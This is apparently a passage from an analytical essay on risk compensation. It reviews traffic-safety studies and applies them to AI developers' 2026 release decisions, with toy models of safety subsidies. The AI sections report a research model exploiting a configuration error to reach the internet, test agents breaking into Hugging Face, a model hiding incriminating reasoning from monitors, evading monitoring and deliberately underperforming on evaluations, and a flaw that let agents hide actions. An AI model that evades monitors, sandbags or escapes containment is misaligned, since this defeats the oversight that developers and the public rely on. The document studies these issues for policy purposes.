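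Economists' accounts of how societies should adopt risky technologies differ in a similar way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) contrasts work by Acemoglu and Lensman, where society learns about the dangers as time passes and should adopt the technology gradually, with work by Joshua Gans, where people learn by using the technology and faster adoption is generally better. If the most useful safety lessons come from watching AI systems in use, delaying their release also delays the lessons. This is a fairly strong argument for early release when people can repair the harm, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but a much weaker one when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody would survive to learn from.

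## How much people offset safety gains in other risky activities

The models in the earlier sections can produce almost any offset share, so this section looks at what people have done when real activities became safer. Most of the evidence comes from roads and racetracks. Ordinary drivers seem to offset little of the benefit of seat belts, but much more of the benefit of better brakes and faster acceleration. Estimates for racing drivers range from about a fifth of the safety gain to all of it.

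*The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that nearly all the early studies measured drivers' responses indirectly. Some researchers compared the number of lives a safety measure saved with the engineers' forecast, which may have been too optimistic. Others checked whether more pedestrians and motorcyclists died as cars became safer for their occupants. That test misses any extra crashes that kill only car occupants.

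### US car safety standards

Besides seat belts, the US rules that Peltzman studied required padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, energy-absorbing steering columns and stronger windshields, according to Econlib. His 1975 conclusion that the rules had not reduced road deaths would mean an offset share of about 100%. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from December 1975, Peltzman made the milder claim that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

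Peltzman used trends in published death figures, and their relation to economic and other conditions, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. His result depends on that estimate, which can change a lot if different other causes are included. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths inside cars.

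Robertson later used much more detailed data, on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in that period. If drivers had become more reckless, regulated cars should have been in more fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but he found somewhat fewer. He adjusted for vehicle type and age, but people who drive newer cars may still differ from those who drive older ones, which could explain part of the difference.

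Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with a richer data set and found, unlike Peltzman, that the standards had saved many lives, with little or no sign of offsetting. Together with Crandall and Graham's finding of a partial offset, this makes a full offset look unlikely. The exact size of the offset remains uncertain because all these researchers had to separate the effect of one set of national rules from everything else that was changing on American roads.

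### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws offer a better test because US states passed them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They had data on how many people wore belts, which most earlier researchers lacked.

Those figures are hard to interpret on their own because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Comparing belt use with deaths may therefore make belts appear to cause deaths. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each law raised belt use, then how deaths changed with that increase alone. They argue that the timing of each state's law depended mostly on politics rather than on a rise in deaths.

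Their results, converted here to a 10% increase in belt use, depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states with one another | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Follow each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Use only the increase in belt use that laws caused | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The first row looks like strong evidence for risk compensation, and Cohen and Einav think it explains why some earlier researchers believed they had found the effect. In the last row, the change in deaths outside cars is too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Einav also looked at accident counts in 17 states over six years and again found no clear effect of belt use.

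A result near zero does not rule out some offset. Based on the standard error that Cohen and Einav report, the 95% range for deaths outside cars runs from a 2.8% fall to a 2.0% rise. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars in this period, and about 5,000 died outside them. Even a 2.0% rise in deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside them.

One of Cohen and Einav's results does point towards risk compensation. In one version of their analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% in states with primary laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt. They couldn't explain this rise, and it disappeared when they changed the form of the equation. If the rise were real and applied to the whole country, it would again offset about a fifth of the lives that primary laws save inside cars.

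Cohen and Einav's study also includes a shortfall that looks like risk compensation. The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68% to 90%, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the gap to the government's method of inferring belt use from drivers in fatal crashes. Someone who took the government's figure as the direct effect would instead calculate an offset share of 46% to 73%.

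Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and the main results showed no clear change in deaths outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions of the analysis after states replaced a weaker law with a primary one. The evidence is therefore strong that seat belts save lives overall, and fairly strong that any offset is small.

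### Brakes, acceleration and crosswalks

Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reached a similar conclusion about seat belts from older research, including a test-track study in which drivers didn't change their speed when they put on or took off a belt. His estimated range corresponds to an offset share between −20% and 10%. He found larger responses to changes that affect how a car handles.

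In one experiment, Evans and a colleague asked drivers to wait at a crossing and pull out in front of an approaching car at the last moment they were willing to. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between fast and slow acceleration. Fast acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, an offset of 74%. The drivers knew they were in an experiment on private roads, so they might behave differently in ordinary traffic.

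A study of taxis in Munich gives better evidence about real driving. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking during hard braking. An analysis of earlier German crashes had predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, but about the same number in total as taxis without them. Their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice. Because the additional crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, Evans concludes that the brakes reduced harm, though by less than expected. The offset share was therefore about 100% for the number of crashes and lower for the harm they did.

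Random assignment matters because reckless drivers may be especially keen to buy safety equipment. German insurers found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, but that could reflect who chose to buy them. Hoy (2023) separates the question of who buys a safety technology from how it changes their driving. For seat belts, the selection seems to go the other way, since careful drivers are the most likely to wear them.

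Evans also describes a safety measure that seems to have made people less safe. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. If so, the offset share is above 100%, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how much the paint would have helped pedestrians who stayed alert. Alternatively, the painted crosswalks may have been more dangerous before they were painted.

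### Motor racing

Racing data avoid many of the problems that make road studies hard to interpret. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes the economist Russell Sobel as saying he could compare "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions". Safety equipment is also mandatory for every driver, so researchers don't have to guess who is wearing a belt.

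Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers took more risks as their cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that the data ran from 1972 to 1993 and that the main estimate was about 2% more reckless driving for a 10% improvement in safety. As a check, Sobel and Nesbit looked at five drivers, including Richard Petty, who had raced through most of the period. These drivers also had more accidents as the cars got safer.

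Total injuries still fell, according to a passage quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). If "10% safer" means a crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more crashes, injuries would fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset share of 18%. This conversion is rough, and accidents may also have risen over the two decades for other reasons, such as faster cars or closer races.

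Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a more sudden change, when NASCAR made drivers wear a head and neck support (the HANS device). Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, notes that Sobel and Nesbit's data didn't cover this change. Pope and Tollison found that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. The device didn't protect spectators or pit crews, so the rule affected them only by changing how drivers behaved.

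ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that accidents had increased over the previous five years, but that injuries had fallen and nobody had died in about 3,000 crashes in competition. NASCAR had also cushioned the track walls and strengthened the seats in those years, so it is difficult to say how much the HANS device contributed to the rise in accidents or the fall in injuries.

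Formula One drivers may have offset all the gains from safety changes made between 1963 and 1973. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* found that these changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to be fatal. Few people raced in Formula One, so a handful of accidents could change this estimate considerably.

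### Why the estimates differ

The offset shares below count different things, so the table is better for seeing the spread than for ranking the activities:

| Safety measure | Source | What it counts | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car standards | Peltzman's 1975 study | All road deaths | About 100% |
| US car standards | Garbacz | Road deaths | Little or none |
| Seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav | Deaths outside cars | None detected |
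| Seat belts | Evans | Several kinds of evidence | −20% to 10% |
| Faster acceleration | Crossing experiment in Evans | Seconds of safety margin | 74% |
| Anti-lock brakes | Munich taxis in Evans | Number of crashes | About 100% |
| Painted crosswalks | Pedestrian study in Evans | Pedestrians hit | Probably above 100% |
| Safer NASCAR cars | Sobel and Nesbit | Driver injuries | About 18% |
| Safer Formula One cars | *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* | Driver casualties | About 100% |

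People can respond only to safety measures they know about. Evans expects almost no response to the beams inside car doors, because most drivers have never heard of them. But knowing about a measure can't be enough to change how people drive, since drivers fasten their seat belts on every trip and still seem to drive much as they did without them.

The potential gain from extra risk probably matters more. Better brakes let a driver approach a junction faster, and stronger acceleration lets him pull out into a shorter gap, but a seat belt doesn't help him save time. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, although they kept some of the extra safety. In racing, small gains in position are valuable enough that even crash protection changes how people drive. This fits Trammell's argument that the offset shrinks when people are already getting most of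 what an activity can give them.

Competition raises the reward for taking risks, but the racing studies don't isolate its effect because racing drivers also differ from commuters in skill and probably in their taste for danger. The small offset Sobel and Nesbit found also suggests that drivers can compete fiercely without losing most of a safety gain. A NASCAR driver who crashes usually loses the race, so better protection from injury removes only one of his reasons to drive carefully.

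Part of the harm usually falls on somebody else, which can lead people to take more risks even when safety technology hasn't changed. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths in US states between 1970 and 1998. This is moral hazard rather than risk compensation. The pedestrians in the crosswalk study, by contrast, were risking their own lives, so if they became careless, it was because they misjudged the danger.

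Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that people's delay in adjusting their behavior may help explain why many follow-ups to Peltzman found little or no offset. Longer-term seat-belt data count against this explanation. According to Anderson and colleagues, primary seat-belt laws cut deaths inside cars by about 5% in the first year and almost 9% after four or more years, and deaths outside cars did not rise over the same period.

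These studies could still miss a slower response, the change in speed limits that Trammell mentions. Cohen and Einav found that limits of 70 miles per hour or more were associated with about 9% more deaths among people in cars and 19% more among people outside them. They adjusted for speed limits as a separate cause. If legislators raised the limits partly because people now wore seat belts, some of those deaths would be part of the offset, but the seat-belt estimates would exclude them.

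People can adjust quickly when a danger is obvious. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, and Building Speed reports that car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks before returning to normal. Deaths took two years to get back to their old level. This is risk compensation in reverse, as drivers took more care while the roads felt dangerous and relaxed once they got used to the change.

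### What carries over to AI developers

An AI safeguard that makes a stronger system usable is more like better brakes than a seat belt, because the developer can do something valuable with the added safety. The low offset for seat belts is therefore a poor guide to such safeguards. It may be a better guide to measures that limit the damage after something goes wrong and do little to make a stronger product possible. But the racing studies suggest that people in close competition may take more risks in response to this kind of protection too.

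The traffic evidence also comes from people who see the consequences of risk repeatedly. A driver has near misses, and a city can count how many pedestrians cars hit at each crossing. Even so, experience fades as new people replace those who had it. Building Speed estimated in 2015 that only eight of NASCAR's full-time drivers had raced in 2001, when Dale Earnhardt died at Daytona. AI developers have had no catastrophe of the kind the models describe, so they must judge a safeguard from tests and argument. They could easily overreact to one that looks impressive, as the pedestrians perhaps did, or fail to notice how much safer a less obvious one has made them.

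A seat belt protects only the person wearing it, so any speeding it encourages leaves pedestrians worse off. A safeguard that makes an AI catastrophe less likely protects everyone, including people who never use the system, so outsiders lose only if the developer's response more than cancels the direct benefit. However, a racing driver who misjudges a risk may die, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm had no part in the decision to take the risk. A developer that ignores the harm to them will take more risk from the start, but it won't necessarily offset a larger share of a safety gain.

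Averages are less informative for AI because there are only a few leading developers. Better brakes may make the average driver safer even if one driver in a thousand reacts very badly to them, but if one of five AI companies reacts that badly to better safety technology, its response could determine the total risk. Researchers also can't wait for enough catastrophes to measure the effect. Cohen and Einav had data on about 40,000 deaths a year and still couldn't rule out a modest offset. For AI, the evidence has to come from what companies do before a disaster, such as when they release a model and which precautions they keep.

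## Whether AI developers hold back for safety and speed up when safeguards improve

Evidence of risk compensation at an AI company would have three parts: the company holds back a release or training run because of the danger, it goes ahead once a safeguard is available, and someone then measures the remaining risk to calculate the offset share.

When Trammell's careful developer releases a stronger system after a safety breakthrough, it looks from outside the same as a reckless company that happened to finish its stronger system that month. The order of events can't distinguish them, so one has to know what each company could have released earlier and why it didn't.

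### The debate over human feedback

Trammell gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a possible example of risk compensation in AI. The main public argument about it took place in 2023, under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, thought RLHF had so far done little for companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought others would have developed it eventually.

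A critic replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had probably drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the easy access and people not having noticed how good language models already were. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the extra money might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AI several times as much as the same amount of other spending, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence.

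They had little evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI had trained one version of its GPT-3.5 models without full RLHF and the next version with it, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. Another reader pointed out that the two might also differ in their original training data. The critic's side cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of how badly a product could do without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

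Most of this argument is about whether RLHF made AI more useful, which isn't risk compensation, but one exchange comes closer. The critic said the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, while Christiano thought the underlying models had simply been too weak. If the critic was right, companies may have been holding chatbots back for fear of embarrassment until RLHF removed that fear. On Christiano's account, they had nothing worth holding back. Without records of what companies decided not to release before ChatGPT, RLHF is a plausible example of risk compensation but not an established one.

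### Anthropic's two versions of one model

There is much better evidence of restraint in 2026, when two leading companies delayed or limited their strongest models and gave danger as the reason:

| Decision | Restraint | Release of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos models | April: no general release | June: general release with filters |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | August: delay | September: release with new safeguards |
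| OpenAI's most advanced training | September: pause | October: restart after a security overhaul |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back | None as of 18 November |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None: dropped in February | None: no new safeguard prompted the change |

In April, Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic made a wider release conditional on progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

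By June, Anthropic was selling a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model that can't complete the dangerous ones. Anthropic also released the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. It repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.1 performs dramatically better than Fable 5.

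Anthropic held back and then relaxed that restraint, and it is fairly open about the link to safeguards. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, it says it developed the Fable models with safeguards so that it could release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly for most customers. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

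It is much harder to say whether the public is at more or less risk than in April. The filters prevent some misuse, but there is more capability for them to block each time the model improves. Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Mythos 5.1 on all three cybersecurity and protein-design tests for which Anthropic lists results for both. Anyone who got past the safeguards on Opus 5.5 would therefore have a model that does better on those tests than one Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations.

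Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether, without the filters, it would have kept these models restricted or sold them anyway once a competitor offered something similar. Some of the restraint also wasn't the company's choice. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved it.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

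OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to supplying all three parts of the evidence. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the "Critical" level, for which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

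A second event had already made OpenAI more cautious. In July, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Among the new precautions, monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

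OpenAI, which had held back because of the danger, restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged the new safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the delay.

OpenAI also published test results. When tested with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. With the usual protections against misuse switched off for both models, Sol tried to attack those systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

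These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they don't show that it is less dangerous overall. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra also sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to.

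The published comparison also leaves out a case needed to calculate the offset share, which is Sol with Astra's new safeguards. It compares Astra with the new safeguards to Sol with the old ones. The direct effect of the safety work is how much it would have reduced risk if OpenAI had applied it to Sol and released nothing stronger.

The length of the delay is uncertain too, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before August. Without the new safeguards, it might have held Astra back for months, or it might have released Astra anyway in response to a rival's release. The safeguards may also change, since OpenAI expects them to cause more friction at first than it intends in the long run and plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some of those changes would only correct false alarms. But if better monitoring led the company to relax other precautions, that would be risk compensation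 even if Astra never changed.

### Paused training, a shelved model and a dropped pledge

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while other reports say 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

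Here too, OpenAI held back and then resumed, although the loss of internet access means that it didn't fully return to its old way of working. It would probably have resumed eventually even with weaker defences, but nobody can say when. The remaining risk is also uncertain. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. A company that restarts work because it trusts a flawed safeguard is like the developer that overestimates S.

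OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra so far. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, cites it as an example of a model the company has held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company adds that its new requirements, including written safety cases, slow down releases in general. This restraint fits Trammell's prediction that developers would hold back more as AI became more powerful, and it weakens the objection in the comments on *Notes on risk compensation* that they aren't holding back at all. Outsiders can't check whether cost or disappointing performance also played a part.

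The last row of the table is a pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The reasoning that Axios quotes is about what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures, which suggests that Anthropic was worried about competitors. No new safeguard seems to have prompted the change, so it isn't evidence of risk compensation. It is also unclear whether the pledge would ever have caused a pause. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview two months after dropping the pledge, so a company's formal promises can be a poor guide to how cautious it will be.

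### Whether safeguards cause releases

Safeguards and releases would tend to arrive together even if better safeguards never led developers to take more risks. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Anthropic's filters fit this account, since the company built them so that it could sell Mythos-level capabilities.

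In Trammell's model, outsiders supply S and the developer responds, but in the 2026 cases the companies did much of the safety work themselves because they wanted to go ahead. Suppose an outside researcher publishes a filter that a company would otherwise have built three months later. If the filter was the only thing holding up a release, publishing it brings the release forward by three months. If the company was also waiting for computer chips, publishing it may not change the date. The company's announcement would look the same in both cases, so the researcher couldn't tell from it whether the filter sped up the release.

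### An experiment with a simulated race

Researchers can set the level of danger in an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players acted as companies competing in pairs, and the main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front when the race ended won a £2 prize, most of the money at stake.

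Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything. The chance of losing all earnings from the race was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The last column is a rough calculation from the average share of unsafe choices:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Risk for an average player who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
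| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They later added a 10% group, whose players chose unsafe development somewhat more often, though the difference was barely statistically significant. This group also played at a different time, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other factors, the researchers found no clear effect of the maximum risk on choices after the first round.

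Taken at face value, the results imply very little risk compensation. If a safety improvement cut the maximum risk from 60% to 10% and nobody changed their behaviour, the winner's risk would fall from 33.5% to 5.6%. It falls to 6.4% instead, so changes in behaviour offset about 3% of the expected reduction. But the rules of the game made a large offset impossible because they capped the risk at 10%. Even if everyone had chosen unsafe development in every round, the offset would have been only 16%. A real company faces no such cap and can respond to a safeguard by building a system more dangerous than any it had considered before.

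The players responded more strongly to each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. After a round in which both had played safely, the odds were about a third higher for each additional step a player was behind. That result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and it disappeared for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

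The experiment gives some support to the view that competition matters more than the level of danger. If that view is right, a safeguard could affect a race mainly by letting one company move faster, prompting its rivals to speed up too. But the players risked only a few pounds of their own money, and nobody else could be hurt, so the experiment can't show how executives would treat a risk to the public.

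### How to measure the offset share for AI

A study of real companies would need to measure risk for the old system with the old safeguards, the old system with the new safeguards, and the new system with the new safeguards. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get a model to carry out a serious cyberattack. The example below uses the refusal rates from OpenAI's jailbreak tests and assumes that the new safeguards would have worked just as well on the old model. The success rates are invented. The old model succeeds in 5% of the attacks it agrees to attempt, and the new one in 20%.

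| Model | Safeguards | Attacks attempted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 410 | 20.5 |
| Old | New | 85 | 4.3 |
| New | New | 85 | 17 |

The new safeguards alone would prevent about 16 successful attacks, but the stronger model brings back about 13, so the offset share is about 78%. If the new model succeeded in more than 24% of its attempts, there would be more successful attacks than before. In either case, a company that published only its refusal rates would appear to have made a big safety improvement.

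These tests would measure how much risk the stronger model adds, but not whether the safeguard caused its release. To find that out, the company could file two plans with an outside evaluator before the safeguard was ready. One would state what the company would release, when and to whom if the safeguard arrived on time, and the other what it would do if the safeguard took another six months. The difference between the plans is the company's own estimate of how the safeguard affects its release decisions. The company might misjudge this effect or misstate it to look responsible, so the evaluator would have to compare the plans with what the company later did.

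A stronger study design would introduce safeguards at times that don't depend on how eager the company is to go ahead. OpenAI's clean-up after the Hugging Face incident came fairly close. OpenAI paused many research projects at once, then decided one by one which could safely resume as new controls arrived. Records of those decisions could show how quickly work restarted after each control and whether the researchers then attempted anything riskier than before. The order wasn't random, because OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment projects, but a company could choose at random among equally urgent projects. This needn't delay protection for anyone, since all of those projects would be waiting for the controls anyway.

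Studying many small decisions would also help make up for the small number of companies. The results might not apply to the biggest decisions, such as whether to train the next model. The study would have to run for several years to detect slow responses, and it would need to cover training and internal use as well as public releases, because the incidents of July and September both happened during OpenAI's own testing and research.

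The tests may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers told it to. If stronger models look weaker than they are, the study will underestimate the risk they add and report too small an offset. Testers could estimate this error by telling a model to hide a skill they know it has and counting how often the tests miss it.

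## When subsidies for safety raise the chance of catastrophe

Governments and philanthropists have to decide whether to pay for AI safety before anyone has measured the offset share. The effect of their money depends a lot on whether it funds research that every developer may use for free, pays part of a developer's own safety costs, or makes computing power ("compute") cheaper for developers to use as they like.

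### Free research and payments for safety work

Free research adds to S directly, but the developer may respond by cutting its own safety work as well as by choosing a higher C. To add this crowding out to Trammell's model, suppose S is the sum of free research and the safety work the developer buys. As in an earlier example, k = 1 and the developer gains nothing by going beyond C = 3. One developer pays 0.2 per unit of safety, in the same units as its payoff. Another has fewer skilled researchers and pays 0.4.

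| Free research | Total S at a cost of 0.2 | Survival at a cost of 0.2 | Total S at a cost of 0.4 | Survival at a cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 61% | 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 6 | 61% | 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% | 10 | 74% |

The developer with cheap safety work wants S to be about 6 and buys whatever free research doesn't supply. Doubling free research from 2 to 4 saves it money and changes nothing else. The other developer finds safety too expensive to buy, so the free research raises its S, and it responds by moving from C = 1 to C = 3. Crowding out prevents this backfire for the first developer, even though it looks like a waste of public money.

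Paying part of a developer's own safety costs avoids this kind of crowding out, because the developer gets the money only if it does the work. Suppose there are 2 units of free research and the government pays half the safety costs of the developer whose safety work is cheap. That developer then buys 7.3 units instead of 4, and survival rises from 61% to 72%. The government's share costs about 0.73. At 0.2 a unit, the same money would pay for about 3.7 units of free research, all of which the developer would have bought anyway.

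These payments can backfire too. Here is what happens when the government pays part of the costs of the developer with expensive safety work, again with 2 units of free research:

| Share of the cost the government pays | Safety the developer buys | C | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 61% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3 | 52% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3 | 61% |
| 75% | 7.3 | 3 | 72% |

If a subsidy covers 25% of the cost of safety, the developer finds it worthwhile to buy some safety and build the stronger system, but doesn't buy enough to make that system as safe as the weaker one. The chance of survival rises above its original level only if the subsidy covers more than half the cost.

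The funder also has to know what counts as safety work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that a developer under outside pressure will choose measures that satisfy the outsiders, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. A company could collect a subsidy for tests that impress a government agency but prevent very little harm. That would mostly waste money, but it could also raise the risk if the company believed in the tests and built a more powerful system because of them.

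### Why higher risk is not always a loss

Suppose a safety advance raises the chance of survival at every capability level C above zero. A developer that kept its old C would be better off, because it would get the same benefits with a better chance of surviving to enjoy them. It will choose a higher C only if it prefers that even more. So a decision-maker who weighs all the consequences and judges the risk correctly can't be worse off with better safety technology, even if a catastrophe becomes more likely. This is a version of what economists call an envelope argument.

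When a safety improvement is small, nearly all of the developer's gain comes from the improvement itself, and very little comes from the developer's response. Suppose S rises from 2 to 2.1 for Trammell's developer with k = 1 and no limit on C. If the developer kept C = 1, its expected value would rise from 1.213 to 1.242 and the probability of survival would rise from 60.7% to 62.1%. Moving to its new best choice, C = 1.1, raises expected value only slightly more, to 1.244, but lowers the probability of survival to 59.2%, below its original level.

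People who bear costs that the developer ignores have no such guarantee. Suppose society gets the same benefit from capability as the developer but has much more to lose in a catastrophe, so its k is 10 instead of 1. The developer still chooses C to suit itself:

| S | C | Survival | Developer's expected value | Society's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 6.67 |
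| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.07 | 7.72 |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 7.73 | 11.22 |

When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer gains and society loses. If the developer had kept C = 1, society's expected value would have risen to 8.57. Small improvements produce the same conflict. When S rises from 2 to 2.1, the developer gains less than 0.002 by moving from C = 1 to C = 1.1, while society loses about 0.26.

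The lower rows show that society can also gain while risk rises. Between S = 4 and S = 20, the chance of survival falls by 8 percentage points, but society's expected value almost doubles because the benefits of capability keep growing. Readers who doubt that AI's benefits could grow that much have reason to give those rows little weight.

The rise from 2 to 4 makes society worse off only if society's k is above about 6. The result also depends on how much the public benefits from AI. If each unit of C were worth 2 to society instead of 1, society's expected value would rise from 7.28 to 7.56, even with k = 10. A company that ignores most of the harm it could cause may also ignore most of the good it does for its customers, so we can't assume that its response makes society worse off. But a k well above 6 seems plausible for a catastrophe that could kill people all over the world.

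Competition also weakens the envelope argument, because no developer can make its rivals keep their old C. An agreement among developers would solve only part of the problem. In Gan's model of three racing companies, companies that coordinate take account of the danger to one another but not of losses to everyone else.

### Cheap compute in a race

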